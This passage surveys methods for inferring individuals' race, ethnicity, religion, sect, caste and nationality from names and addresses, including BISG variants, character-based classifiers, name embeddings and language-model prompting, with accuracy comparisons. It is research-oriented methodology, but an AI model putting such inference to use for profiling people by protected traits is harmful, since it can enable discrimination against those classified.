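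The fully Bayesian version of BISG by Imai and colleagues treats the census count as an imperfect measure of who lives in a block. It adds one to each group's count, so that none starts at zero, and then adds the other voters in the block according to their predicted races. Those predictions depend on one another, so the software assigns every voter a race at random, using the current probabilities, and keeps revising the assignments one voter at a time. Imai and colleagues ran 1,500 rounds and discarded the first 500. The computation for all six states took less than three hours on a laptop.

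Adding one to each count can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a surname is 95% Hispanic and 5% White, and the census counted 45 people in a block, all of them White. With five groups, the adjusted counts are 46 White people and one person in each of the other groups, so the block is treated as 2% Hispanic. If the national population is 19% Hispanic and 58% White, the probability that a resident with this surname is Hispanic rises from zero to 56%, before the software takes the other voters into account.

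With census surnames alone, this repair reduced the share of voters assigned to the wrong group from 16.7% to 13.2%. Imai and colleagues matched voter files from late 2020 and early 2021 to block counts from 2010. People had had ten years to move, so the gain may be smaller soon after a census.

### Adding first names

Surnames and addresses still do a poor job of identifying Black people in mostly White areas, and first names can help. In 2018 Ioan Voicu introduced BIFSG, which adds the first name as a third source of information by multiplying the BISG result for each group by

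P(group | first name) / P(group)

In tract B of the invented example, the surname and address gave a 10% probability of being Black. Suppose 60% of people with the person's first name are Black, 30% are White and 2% are Asian. Adding the first name raises the probability of being Black to 56%, so a hard classifier would label the person correctly.

Until the 2020 census table came out, BIFSG usually relied on first names from mortgage applications. The list that Tzioumis (2018), in *Demographic aspects of first names*, compiled from them covers only 4,250 names. (The 91,526 that Li counts are presumably all the names in the underlying applications, including those too rare to publish.)

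BIFSG also needs a stronger independence assumption, that within each group the first name is unrelated to both the surname and the place. This does not hold for a name like Maria Santos, because Filipinos are more likely than other Asian Americans to be named Maria and also more likely to be named Santos. BIFSG assumes that Asian women named Maria are no more likely than other Asian people to have the surname Santos, so it will tend to understate the probability that a Maria Santos is Asian.

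Imai and colleagues tested adding names with and without their correction for zero counts. In the table below, "all names" means first names, middle names and extra surnames, all from voter files. For each state, they used names from only the other five states, so that no voter's own record could help classify that voter.

| | BISG, census surnames | Fully Bayesian, census surnames | BISG, all names | Fully Bayesian, all names |
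|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters in the wrong group | 16.7% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| Recall, White | 91% | 93% | 91% | 93% |
| Recall, Black | 73% | 79% | 77% | 82% |
| Recall, Hispanic | 81% | 83% | 76% | 88% |
| Recall, Asian | 50% | 60% | 59% | 70% |
| Recall, Other | 5% | 8% | 5% | 8% |

The extra names and the correction for zero counts each reduced the overall error by about the same amount, and using both reduced it most. With standard BISG, the extra names helped identify Black and Asian voters but reduced recall for Hispanic voters from 81% to 76%. Even the best version missed 92% of the voters in the "Other" category. The extra names also made the probabilities for Hispanic and Asian voters somewhat less calibrated, which matters to anyone who averages the probabilities instead of assigning each voter to a single group.

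### Surnames missing from the table

Adding an address to a surname helps little when the surname is missing from the census table, as it is for about 10% of Americans. Standard software then uses the national racial shares in place of the shares for that surname. P(group | surname) becomes P(group), which cancels out of the formula and leaves only the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. For example, the software gives a woman with a rare Vietnamese surname an 80% probability of being White if she lives in a tract that is 80% White.

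*Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) examined random samples of a million voters each from Florida and North Carolina. Hispanic voters made up 31% of voters with unlisted surnames but 10% of those with listed ones. For Hispanic and Asian voters with unlisted surnames, standard BISG was barely better than a classifier that ignored both name and address.

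The eBISG method uses similar names to estimate the racial make-up of surnames missing from the census table. An existing language model first turns each surname into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers. Similar names get similar numbers. A neural network trained on the surnames in the table then predicts racial make-up from these numbers. A second version does the same for first names. A third uses the full name, including the middle name, and is trained on two million voters in four other southern states. It can therefore learn which first names and surnames go together instead of assuming that they are independent.

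The full-name version helped most. For each census tract, Dasanaike and Imai compared a group's average predicted probability with its actual share, then averaged the errors across tracts. The table gives these errors in percentage points for voters with unlisted surnames.

| | Standard BISG | eBISG, surname | eBISG, full name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic, North Carolina | 12.2 | 9.6 | 3.0 |
| Hispanic, Florida | 8.1 | 7.3 | 5.3 |
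| Asian, North Carolina | 6.2 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| Asian, Florida | 5.3 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| Black, North Carolina | 10.0 | 9.6 | 5.3 |
| Black, Florida | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.1 |

The effect on a whole electorate is much smaller because most voters have listed surnames. Among all North Carolina voters, the error for the Hispanic share fell only from 4.5 to 4.0 points. The full-name version was trained on data from the South and may also do less well elsewhere. Its gains were already smaller for Hispanic voters in Florida, who make up a larger share of the electorate there than in the four training states.

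Splitting hyphenated surnames is simpler and might achieve part of the gain. Dasanaike and Imai give twelve examples of voters with unlisted surnames, six of them hyphenated, such as Martinez-Vega and Johnson-Cates. Looking up Martinez or Johnson separately would provide useful information, but none of the five methods they compared does this. They also did not test eBISG against the extra surnames that Imai and colleagues took from voter files, so it is unclear how much embeddings add for users who already have a longer list.

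eBISG corrects the surname data and the fully Bayesian version corrects the block counts, so users can combine the two. But eBISG still has to be trained on a table of names and races, which few countries have. The list-based BISG of Chasalow and colleagues uses lists of names typical of each group instead.

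## Learning origin from the spelling of names

Any list of names leaves some people out. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2020), in *It's All in the Name*, predicted the religion of 17,207 people from an Indian household survey. An older program that looked up each part of a name in a reference list, allowing for variant spellings, could classify only 58% of them. Models that learn from spelling could classify everyone, because they rely on letter sequences that new names share with names in the training data.

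### Adding up the pieces

The simplest of these models cut a name into short overlapping pieces. The surname Saifuddin contains eight two-letter pieces (SA, AI, IF, FU, UD, DD, DI, IN) and seven three-letter ones (SAI, AIF, IFU, FUD, UDD, DDI, DIN). During training, the model gives each piece a weight that reflects how strongly it indicates a group, such as Muslim or non-Muslim names. To classify a name, the model adds up the weights of its pieces.

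| Evidence | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting score, before reading the name | −2.3 |
| IF | +1.0 |
| FU | +0.9 |
| DD | +0.8 |
| DDI | +1.5 |
| The other 11 pieces together | +0.1 |
| **Total** | **+2.0** |

The formula 1 / (1 + e^−score) turns a score into a probability. The starting score of −2.3 corresponds to 9%, the share of Muslims in the Indian survey, and the total of 2.0 corresponds to 88%. This method is called logistic regression. A support vector machine, another common method, also adds up weights but chooses them by a different rule.

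The four pieces with large weights are real clues. In one of Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's models, each was among the ten pieces of its length that pointed most strongly to a Muslim name. DDI comes from the Arabic ending "-uddin", meaning "of the faith", and the sound F does not exist in Sanskrit, the source of many Hindu names. DEV points away from a Muslim name because it means "god" in Sanskrit.

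Adding up weights ignores the order of the pieces, but this seems to reduce accuracy very little. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi compared the models by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number and is low if either is low. The support vector machine averaged 0.77 over six religions, and a neural network averaged 0.68. When the models misclassified Buddhists, Christians, Jains and Sikhs, they mostly labeled them Hindu. Many Indian converts to Christianity keep their Hindu names, so better use of the spelling would not help classify them. Adding the name of a parent or spouse raised the support vector machine's score to 0.83.

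EthnicSeer also uses logistic regression, applied to pieces of a name's pronunciation as well as its spelling. Wu and colleagues report F1 scores for its 12 groups ranging from 0.79 for Arabic names to 0.96 for Japanese names.

### Reading the letters in order

Recurrent neural networks process a name one piece at a time and keep a running summary, so the effect of a piece can depend on the pieces before it. An early example, *Name Nationality Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2017), predicted the nationality of Olympic athletes more accurately than earlier methods.

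Ethnicolr, the package trained on Florida voter records, uses a recurrent network that splits names into overlapping pairs of letters, so Smith becomes Sm, mi, it, th. According to *Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name*, the network correctly identified 21% of Black voters from the surname alone and 43% from the full name.

Xie (2021), in *Predicting Ethnicity from Names with rethnicity*, used the same Florida file to train a network that reads names letter by letter, forwards and backwards. Early versions treated the full name as one string, so the surname started at a different position in each name. They relied too heavily on the first name and tended to label "Andrew Yang" White. Xie fixed this by giving the first name and surname ten positions each, so the surname always starts at the eleventh. Shorter names are padded with blanks and longer ones are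 cut, so Christensen loses its final n. Xie then trained a much smaller network to imitate the large one, which made the package faster but reduced its average recall from 78% to 76%.

Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, relate all the pieces of a name to one another instead of passing a summary from one piece to the next. Parasurama (2021), in *raceBERT*, started from BERT, a transformer already trained on ordinary English text. BERT has a vocabulary of 30,000 words and word fragments, so it keeps "george" and "smith" whole but splits "nakamoto" into "nak", "amo" and "to". Parasurama worried that BERT might memorise common names, so the study also trained a second transformer from scratch with a vocabulary of only 500 pieces. Both had an average F1 of 0.86.

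That result is inconclusive, because a network can also memorise a name as a sequence of small pieces. Parasurama tested both models on voters who were not in the training data, but many of them must have shared a name with someone who was. A high score on such a test is weak evidence of accuracy on names that are new to the model, which are the main reason to use spelling.

Simpler models can classify names more accurately than neural networks. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) trained six models on the same 60,277 Wikipedia names from 99 nationalities. A support vector machine classified 48.1% of the test names correctly, while two transformers scored 45.0% and 44.6% and a recurrent network scored 40.2%. The networks may have had too little training data, with only about 600 names per nationality. When Inoshita merged the nationalities into 14 regions, each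 group had several times as many names, and the better transformer scored slightly higher than the support vector machine, 69.0% to 68.2%.

### Learning from who writes to whom

NamePrism can classify a name by origin without using its spelling, because people mostly write to others like themselves. Ye, Han and colleagues (2017), in *Nationality Classification Using Name Embeddings*, ranked each email user's contacts by how recently and how often the two had been in touch, kept the top ones, and treated the list as a sentence. A word-embedding algorithm then turned each first name and surname into a vector of 100 numbers.

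The algorithm starts with random numbers and adjusts them to make the following quantity as large as possible for each pair of names, n and m, that occur near each other in a list:

log σ(n · m) + the sum of log σ(−n · r) over several randomly chosen names r

Here n · m multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when they are similar. σ is the formula used above to turn scores into probabilities. The first term moves the embeddings of names that appear in the same contact lists closer together, and the second moves those of random pairs apart. The training uses no labels for where the names come from.

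For the public version built from Twitter, Ye lists Maryam, Fatima, Ayesha and Fatimah as the names closest to Aisha, and Francesca, Carlo, Giovanni and Luigi as the closest to Rocco. Maryam is spelled nothing like Aisha, so a spelling model would have to learn the two separately. The email version worked less well for Black Americans. The nearest neighbour of a mostly White surname was also mostly White 94% of the time, while the nearest neighbour of a mostly Black surname was also mostly Black 59% of the time. That is still well above the 3% chance that a name picked at random from the contact lists would be Black.

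To predict nationality, NamePrism combines the two names with Bayes' rule:

P(nationality | first name, surname) ∝ P(first name | nationality) × P(surname | nationality) × P(nationality)

Like BIFSG, NamePrism assumes that first names and surnames are independent within each group. Using both names lets it distinguish Qiang Lee from John Lee. If a name is common enough in the labelled data, NamePrism uses its frequencies there. Otherwise it averages the nationalities of the labelled names with the closest embeddings, which extends its coverage from about 1 million first names and surnames to 4 million. If neither part of a full name has labels or an embedding, it uses beginnings and endings of three to five letters, and finally the script. For example, it classifies an unknown name in Korean letters as Korean.

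### Why the published scores do not compare

These are the scores that the developers of the older classifiers reported. The F1 figures are averages that count larger groups more heavily.

| Classifier | Test names | Groups | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EthnicSeer | Wikipedia | 12 | Accuracy 0.85 |
| NamePrism | Email and Twitter | 39 | F1 0.81 |
| ethnicolr | Florida voters | 4 | F1 0.83 |
| ethnicolr | Wikipedia | 13 | F1 0.73 |
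| rethnicity | Florida voters, equal numbers per group | 4 | F1 0.76 |
| raceBERT | Florida voters | 5 | F1 0.86 |
| raceBERT | Wikipedia | 13 | F1 0.77 |

These results do not show that raceBERT is better than NamePrism, because choosing among 39 groups is harder than choosing among five, especially when most people belong to one of the five. Calling everyone White would have given an accuracy of 0.74 on ethnicolr's Florida test but 0.25 on rethnicity's, which had equal numbers of people in each group.

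The source of the test names matters just as much. Ye and colleagues compared NamePrism with EthnicSeer on ten groups. NamePrism scored 0.70 on Wikipedia names, against 0.75 for EthnicSeer, and 0.83 on email and Twitter names, against 0.57. Each classifier did better than the other on names from the source it had learned from. Ye and colleagues call the Wikipedia comparison unfair because EthnicSeer had trained on those names, but NamePrism had a similar advantage on the email and Twitter names, since it had trained on 60% of them and the test names came from the remaining 40%.

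An average can also hide failures in small groups. NamePrism's F1 over 39 groups is 0.81, but it is 0.93 for Chinese names, 0.16 for Cambodian names and 0.15 for names from the Maghreb, for which it had few labels.

### The 2026 comparison

The more recent paper *NameBERT* tests three of the older classifiers against its own model, a multilingual version of BERT trained further on the names of academic authors. The developers merged the model's 99 countries into EthnicSeer's 12 groups and NamePrism's 39, so that each pair of classifiers chose among the same groups. The table gives accuracy in per cent, followed by macro-F1, which is the average F1 across groups, with each group counted equally whatever its size. "NameBERT+" was also trained on names that GPT-5 generated for countries with few real ones.

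| | Academic names | Academic names approved by GPT-4o | Approved names plus GPT-5 names | Wikipedia names | GPT-5 names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **12 groups** | | | | | |
| EthnicSeer | 67.7 / 0.55 | 64.8 / 0.57 | 70.9 / 0.59 | 74.8 / 0.62 | 76.3 / 0.63 |
| NameBERT | 80.8 / 0.74 | 82.4 / 0.80 | 73.5 / 0.75 | 80.7 / 0.73 | 78.5 / 0.72 |
| NameBERT+ | 80.6 / 0.74 | 82.1 / 0.80 | 84.9 / 0.82 | 79.9 / 0.73 | – |
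| **39 groups** | | | | | |
| NamePrism | 58.9 / 0.38 | 59.0 / 0.49 | 48.3 / 0.49 | 60.9 / 0.11 | 68.0 / 0.62 |
| NameBERT | 78.7 / 0.60 | 80.2 / 0.71 | 69.8 / 0.63 | 78.3 / 0.50 | 72.2 / 0.64 |
| NameBERT+ | 78.8 / 0.61 | 80.1 / 0.72 | 86.5 / 0.82 | 77.7 / 0.47 | – |
| **99 countries** | | | | | |
| Name2Nat | 46.7 / 0.14 | 32.5 / 0.16 | 21.8 / 0.14 | 95.8 / 0.58 | 23.8 / 0.18 |
| NameBERT | 69.9 / 0.35 | 65.1 / 0.42 | 46.6 / 0.35 | 55.2 / 0.34 | 40.2 / 0.35 |
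| NameBERT+ | 69.8 / 0.36 | 65.2 / 0.44 | 74.2 / 0.57 | 54.4 / 0.30 | – |

Name2Nat scored 95.8% on names it had been trained on, so this score does not show how well it classifies new names. It classified fewer than half the names correctly on every other test.

NameBERT beats the older classifiers on every other test, but by margins that vary. On academic names, where it has the advantage of having trained on similar names, it leads EthnicSeer by 13 percentage points and NamePrism by 20. On the GPT-5 names, which none of the three had trained on, it leads by 2 and 4 points. The Wikipedia results are probably the best evidence that NameBERT is better, because it beats EthnicSeer by 6 points even though EthnicSeer trained on Wikipedia names, which may have included some of the test names.

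Part of NamePrism's deficit may come from the labels. Its developers left the United States, Canada and Australia out of the training data because so many people there have names from elsewhere. In the academic data, someone named Wang at an American university is labeled American. Classifying that person as Chinese presumably counts as an error in the test, though many users would want that answer.

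The invented names did little to improve accuracy on real people's names. They raised accuracy from 48.2% to 50.5% on approved academic names from countries with little data, and slightly reduced overall accuracy on Wikipedia names. The large gain in the third column comes from a test that included names GPT-5 wrote, so it mostly shows that the model had learned the kind of names GPT-5 writes.

### Guessing the majority

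The low macro-F1 scores reflect class imbalance. A model trained to minimise errors will favour large groups when a name is ambiguous. In the Saifuddin example, the starting score of −2.3 has this effect. A name with only one point of evidence for being Muslim would score −1.3, a probability of 21%, and a hard classifier would label it non-Muslim. If half the people in the training data were Muslim, the starting score would be zero, and the same evidence would give a probability of 73%.

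Most people in Florida with a racially ambiguous name are White, so ethnicolr correctly identified 95% of White voters but only 43% of Black voters, even with full names. Native Americans made up 0.3% of raceBERT's data, and it correctly identified 1% of them.

Developers can give errors on small groups more weight during training, as Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi did, or remove members of the large groups from the training data. Xie did the latter for rethnicity. The smallest group by race and gender was Asian men, with 104,632 voters, so Xie drew that many at random from each of the other seven groups. This discarded more than 97% of the White voters.

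Li ran both packages on the 200,000 small-business borrowers whose racial make-up matched the country's.

| | Recall, ethnicolr | Recall, rethnicity | Precision, ethnicolr | Precision, rethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 64% | 88% | 90% | 50% |
| Black | 47% | 76% | 67% | 39% |
| Hispanic | 75% | 76% | 88% | 85% |
| White | 94% | 68% | 83% | 91% |

Rethnicity correctly identified far more of the Asian and Black borrowers than ethnicolr did, but half of the people it labelled Asian and three fifths of those it labelled Black belonged to other groups. Its overall accuracy works out at 72%, against 83% for ethnicolr. The sample had 26,059 Black borrowers, but rethnicity labelled about 51,500 people Black, nearly twice as many, and ethnicolr about 18,200, almost a third too few. In Xie's own test, 70% of the people rethnicity labelled Black were Black, but Black people made up a quarter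 of the test sample, about twice their national share.

Such errors can change the findings of a study. Xie used rethnicity to estimate that Black donors gave 18.0% of the money in American political campaigns in 2010, compared with ethnicolr's estimate of 7.9%. Xie takes the difference as a sign that ethnicolr underestimates minority donations. Li's results suggest that ethnicolr does underestimate them, but also that rethnicity overestimates them, perhaps by more.

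Rebalancing does not have to lower precision this much. Li balanced the training data for a new recurrent network in a similar way, using voters from all 50 states. On the same borrowers, the network identified 71% of those who were Black, with a precision of 59%. Its overall accuracy was about 84%, slightly better than ethnicolr's.

Users can also undo the rebalancing afterwards by multiplying each probability by the group's share of the target population, dividing by its share of the training data, and rescaling the results to sum to 100%. Suppose a model trained on four equal groups gives someone a 50% probability of being Black, 40% of being White, and 5% each of being Hispanic or Asian. With the national shares that Li used, the probability of being Black falls to 20% and the probability of being White rises to 76%. NamePrism offers a similar correction because its data contain about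 ten times as many names from the United Kingdom as from South Africa, although Ye and colleagues put the two countries' populations at about the same size.

The correction should give better estimates of how many people belong to each group, as long as name frequencies within each group are about the same in the target population as in the training data. But a hard classifier using the corrected probabilities would label the person in the example White, and would again miss many of the Black people whom rebalancing had helped it find. A user who wants to find as many members of a small group as possible, and can check the results afterwards, may prefer the uncorrected probabilities.

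## Asking language models about names

Unlike the spelling models, general language models such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT series need no labelled names. The news reports, books and web pages they are trained on often give a person's name alongside their nationality, religion or ethnic group. A user can draw on these associations by typing an instruction.

Dasanaike's instruction is typical. It gives the model a person's name and county and tells it to choose one race or ethnicity from a list of categories. To classify Lebanese voters by religious sect instead, a user only has to change the place and the categories.

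A language model usually returns an answer whether or not the name contains the information. In *Enriching Datasets with Demographics through Large Language Models*, AlNuaimi, Marti and colleagues (2024) asked 12 models for several details about Florida voters, including their dates of birth. Alibaba's Qwen-2 was off by 17.8 years on average for the year of birth, while guessing 1970 for everyone would have been off by 16.2 years.

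### The comparison with BISG

Dasanaike tested six models on 10,000 voters from Florida and 10,000 from North Carolina, all of whom had reported their own race. Each sample had equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters. In North Carolina the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified 83.5% of voters correctly, compared with 68.9% for BISG. The table shows the percentage of each group in Florida that BISG and three of the models classified correctly.

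| Recall, Florida | BISG | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 86.8 | 88.4 | 88.5 | 90.6 |
| Black | 48.8 | 81.7 | 72.2 | 48.9 |
| Hispanic | 88.8 | 92.3 | 91.6 | 91.4 |
| Asian | 48.5 | 72.8 | 61.6 | 51.2 |
| All voters | 68.2 | 83.8 | 78.5 | 70.5 |

Gemini's biggest advantage over BISG was with Black voters. It also identified slightly more of the White voters than BISG did, so it did not gain this advantage by labelling more White people Black, which rethnicity does.

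Half of Gemini's lead over BISG in Florida came from having more information. Gemini was given full names, while BISG had only the surname and county. When Gemini was also limited to the surname and county, its accuracy fell to 76.0% and its lead shrank from 15.6 percentage points to 7.8. Dasanaike did not test BIFSG, which also uses first names, or give BISG the voters' census blocks, which usually improve its predictions.

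The balanced samples also put BISG at a disadvantage. In mostly White counties, BISG tends to label people with ambiguous names White. This is usually right in a random sample of voters, but not in a sample that is only a quarter White. Black and Asian voters, whom BISG often misclassifies, also make up half of each balanced sample. In an electorate that was 65% White, 14% Black, 18% Hispanic and 3% Asian, the recall figures in the table would give BISG an accuracy of about 81% and Gemini about 88%.

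Dasanaike also tested the models on 1,000 local elected officials, about 65% of whom were White. Gemini classified 90.4% correctly, compared with 84.5% for BISG and 88.8% for a method that used photographs as well as names. But Gemini may have recognised some officials. Adding the official's city to the name raised its accuracy by nine points, while adding the county to a Florida voter's name raised it by only one. A city is a more precise location than a county, but it could also help the model identify the individual official.

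Recognition is less likely to explain the results for ordinary voters. North Carolina publishes its voter file online, so the models may have trained on it. People have to request Florida's file, but Gemini did about equally well in both states.

In North Carolina, BISG misclassified about 40% of Black voters in the poorest neighbourhoods and over 65% in the richest, probably because richer neighbourhoods are more likely to be mostly White. The relationship between income and Gemini's errors for Black voters fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). For Hispanic voters, both methods made more errors in richer neighbourhoods.

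Results depend heavily on the model, and also on the wording of the instruction. GPT-4.1-mini identified no more of Florida's Black voters than BISG did, even though it was given their first names. On a sample of 300 Florida voters, six versions of the instruction gave accuracies between 75.7% and 81.3%. Adding the voter's party registration raised Gemini's accuracy by two points, or only six people, on a sample of that size. Including party would also distort any study of how race relates to party, because the model would be more likely to label Democrats as Black.

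### Sects, castes and national totals

The Lebanese electoral roll records each voter's sect, and Dasanaike used it to test the models on the Arabic-script names of 500 voters from each of seven sects.

| Voters correctly identified, % | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-4o | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenian Orthodox | 97.4 | 95.6 | 81.4 |
| Shia | 86.4 | 90.4 | 78.0 |
| Maronite | 77.0 | 71.6 | 66.8 |
| Sunni | 76.8 | 54.0 | 74.6 |
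| Druze | 55.2 | 45.8 | 6.0 |
| Roman Orthodox | 45.2 | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Roman Catholic | 12.2 | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| All | 64.3 | 54.5 | 47.7 |

Guessing at random would identify 14% of each sect, so all three models did worse than chance on Roman Catholics. Overlapping names are one reason, and the label may be another. Chasalow and colleagues, who use the same electoral roll, describe this sect to their model as Melkite Greek Catholic. In English, "Roman Catholic" usually means a different church, and a model that applied the usual meaning would rarely choose that label for a Melkite.

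In India, Gemini chose the correct one of four official caste categories for 74.0% of people in the Bihar land records and 57.0% of village heads in Rajasthan. It identified Scheduled Tribes, the official term for indigenous communities, more accurately in Rajasthan (72.0%) than in Bihar (58.7%), but this was not true of Scheduled Castes. It also distinguished between Scheduled Caste and Scheduled Tribe members of the national parliament in 129 of 130 cases, but this is weak evidence that it can infer caste from names, because its training data could have included information about these politicians.

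For six countries, Dasanaike could compare only the models' totals with census figures, using samples of 500 to 1,000 voters. Gemini's estimates for India were within half a percentage point of the census for every religion. In Uganda, it put 24.7% of voters in the largest ethnic group, the Baganda, who make up 16.5% of the population. In Costa Rica, it classified 0.2% of voters as indigenous, compared with 2.4% in the census. A close match does not prove that the individual labels are right, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

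### Nationality, and knowing the person

Inoshita asked GPT-4.1-mini for the nationality of people in the same Wikipedia collection on which a support vector machine had scored 48.1%, and compared six ways of asking. A second study, *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (Inoshita, 2026), added another. This method asks the model to list up to four politicians, scientists or other public figures, and up to four athletes or entertainers, who have the same or a similar name, and predicts the most common nationality among them. If the model names no one, which happened for 17–18% of names, the method asks for the nationality directly.

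| Accuracy, % | All 99 nationalities | Most common third | Rarest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 75.9 | 79.4 | 72.5 |
| With 14 labelled examples | 73.0 | 74.9 | 70.8 |
| Reasoning step by step | 70.9 | 74.7 | 66.0 |
| Majority vote of five answers | 76.3 | 79.1 | 72.8 |
| Continent first, then region, then nationality | 61.9 | 66.3 | 59.0 |
| Answering, then checking the answer | 77.6 | 80.8 | 73.4 |
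| Recalling famous namesakes | 81.7 | 83.9 | 79.6 |
| Support vector machine | 48.1 | 47.0 | 46.9 |

More elaborate instructions often made the answers worse. Having the model choose a continent, then a region, then a nationality did worst, probably because the model could not recover from a wrong continent. All seven methods did worse on rare nationalities, though the drop was smaller than most when the model recalled namesakes. But Inoshita had removed the 74 nationalities with fewer than 500 names, such as Laotian, so these results do not show how the model handles the nationalities with the least data.

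The choice of test names also favors the model. AlNuaimi and colleagues point out that developers commonly train language models on Wikipedia, so the training data may include the article from which the name and nationality came. The namesake method could then recall the same person. Most people whose names a user might want to classify have no Wikipedia article. In *NameBERT*'s test, the newer GPT-5 was right for only 58.6% of names. The studies used different names and labels, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that Inoshita's are too high for ordinary people.

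Inoshita argues that the language model's errors are mostly near misses, because 86.2% of its answers, including the correct ones, were in the right one of 14 regions. Of the wrong answers, 43% were in the right region, about the same as the 41% for a transformer trained on the names. Many of these were hardly errors. The most common was labelling English people British, followed by labelling Tamils Indian.

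When Inoshita asked the model for the region directly, accuracy was only 71.5%. The model may have divided countries into regions differently from the study. A user who needs regions is therefore likely to do better by asking for the country and grouping the answers into regions.

### List-based BISG

Most of these tests produce a single label for each person, but researchers who study differences between groups need calibrated probabilities. Chasalow and colleagues estimate these probabilities without BISG's surname table, using lists of typical names that a language model can write. Their method has four steps.

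1. **Write the lists.** The researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash for common surnames of each group, with separate requests for subgroups such as Chinese and Indian Americans. They made each request six times, for 300 surnames at a time, and kept the 1,000 surnames in each group that came up most often.
2. **Score every name.** As in eBISG, an existing model turns each surname in the voter file into an embedding. For each group, a small neural network then learns to predict from the embedding whether a name is on the group's list. If Hernandez is on the Hispanic list and Fernandez is not, Fernandez still gets a high score because the two names are similar.
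3. **Group the names into clusters.** An algorithm puts names with similar scores on all the lists into the same cluster. The Florida surnames formed 7,500 clusters.
4. **Use geography to work out who is in each cluster.** If a cluster's names are more common where more Hispanic people live, its members are probably Hispanic.

The scores from the second step cannot serve as probabilities. Lee is on the Asian list and gets a high Asian score, although most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black. The fourth step corrects this by using the following equation for each area:

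P(cluster | area) = the sum over all groups of P(cluster | group) × P(group | area)

The voter file gives the left-hand side of the equation, and the census gives each group's share of the area's population. The only unknown for each group is the share of its members whose names are in the cluster.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two groups and two areas. Area A is 20% Hispanic and 80% White, and 2.4% of its residents have a name in a certain cluster. Area B is 60% Hispanic and 40% White, and the figure there is 6.2%. If *h* is the percentage of Hispanic people with a name in the cluster and *w* is the percentage of White people, then

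0.2*h* + 0.8*w* = 2.4
0.6*h* + 0.4*w* = 6.2

The solution is *h* = 10 and *w* = 0.5. In area A, 2.4% of residents have names in the cluster, and Hispanic people with these names make up 0.2 × 10 = 2.0% of residents. Someone there with such a name has an 83% probability of being Hispanic, compared with 97% in area B. With thousands of areas, the equations will not all hold exactly, so the method uses regression to find the best-fitting values.

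Like BISG, this method assumes that names and places are unrelated within each group, but only at the level of name clusters. Mexican surnames can be more common among Hispanic people in one county and Cuban surnames in another, as long as both are in the same cluster.

### How well the lists work

Chasalow and colleagues tested the method on a million voters each from Florida and North Carolina. They also asked a language model, gpt-oss-120b, for the probability that someone with a given surname belonged to each group, and combined its answers with the same census data on where each group lives. The table compares the methods by average precision, which measures how well they rank people from most to least likely to belong to a group. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the group's share of the population.

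| Average precision | BISG with census surnames | List-based BISG | Asking for probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, Florida | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Black, Florida | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Hispanic, Florida | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Asian, Florida | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| White, North Carolina | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Black, North Carolina | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Hispanic, North Carolina | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
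| Asian, North Carolina | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

List-based BISG comes close to standard BISG for White and Black voters but is much worse for Asian voters, partly because Gemini's list of Asian surnames was poor. Only 17% of the Florida voters with a surname on it were Asian, compared with 64% for a list the researchers drew from census data.

When asked for probabilities, the model ranked voters at least as well as the lists did in seven of the eight rows, but its probabilities for Black voters were less well calibrated. This affected estimates of the share of Black voters in each county who were registered Democrats. In Florida, the typical error was 7.5 percentage points with the model's own probabilities and 4.4 with the lists. For Asian voters, the error was 3.7 points with the model and 4.9 with the lists. In Lebanon, the lists ranked voters better for six of the seven sects.

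The lists may matter less than the method's name suggests. When the researchers clustered the embeddings without lists, the results were about as good for every group once there were enough clusters. The lists mainly helped with small groups when there were fewer clusters. They become essential when nobody knows where the members of each group live.

The researchers tested a problem like this on the 1900 US census, whose published tables gave the number of Asian residents in each county but did not separate Chinese from Japanese people. They counted the residents whose names were on a Chinese or a Japanese list, then scaled up the counts to match the Asian total. If a list covers half of a group, each person with a listed name stands for two members. The resulting rankings were almost as good as those made with the true county figures, scoring 0.52 in both cases for Chinese people and 0.72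 against 0.73 for Japanese people. However, the highest probabilities were too high. Only 73% of the people given about a 97% probability of being Japanese were Japanese.

### When the method fails

The equations have no unique solution if every area has the same mix of groups. Even where the mix varies, the estimates get worse the more a group's names differ from place to place, as Chasalow and colleagues found for most groups in Florida and North Carolina. If the lists are poor and the clusters do not separate the groups, the probabilities fall back to each group's share of the local population.

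Using the lists to estimate where groups live requires two further assumptions. The first is that each list covers the same share of its group everywhere, which might not be true of a list from a regional organisation. The second is that people outside a group don't have names on its list. In 1900, 81% of people with a surname on the Chinese list were not Asian, because names such as Law and Hay are also English or Scottish. The method still worked because these people were only 0.4% of the non-Asian population. It would probably fail for English and Irish Americans, who share many surnames, so the researchers suggest merging such groups.

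None of the three tests covers a country with no figures on where its groups live. Lebanon has not held a census since 1932, but the researchers calculated each sect's share of every town and village from the electoral roll, which records sect. Someone with only the names would have to get those shares from a survey or estimate them from the lists of names.

### Where no record of ethnicity exists

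These methods let researchers study groups that official statistics leave out. In Lebanon, parliamentary seats are divided by sect, and a proposal to lower the voting age has stalled because younger Lebanese are more likely than older ones to be Muslim. List-based BISG estimated the share of young adults in each sect and district with a typical error of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 using place of residence alone.

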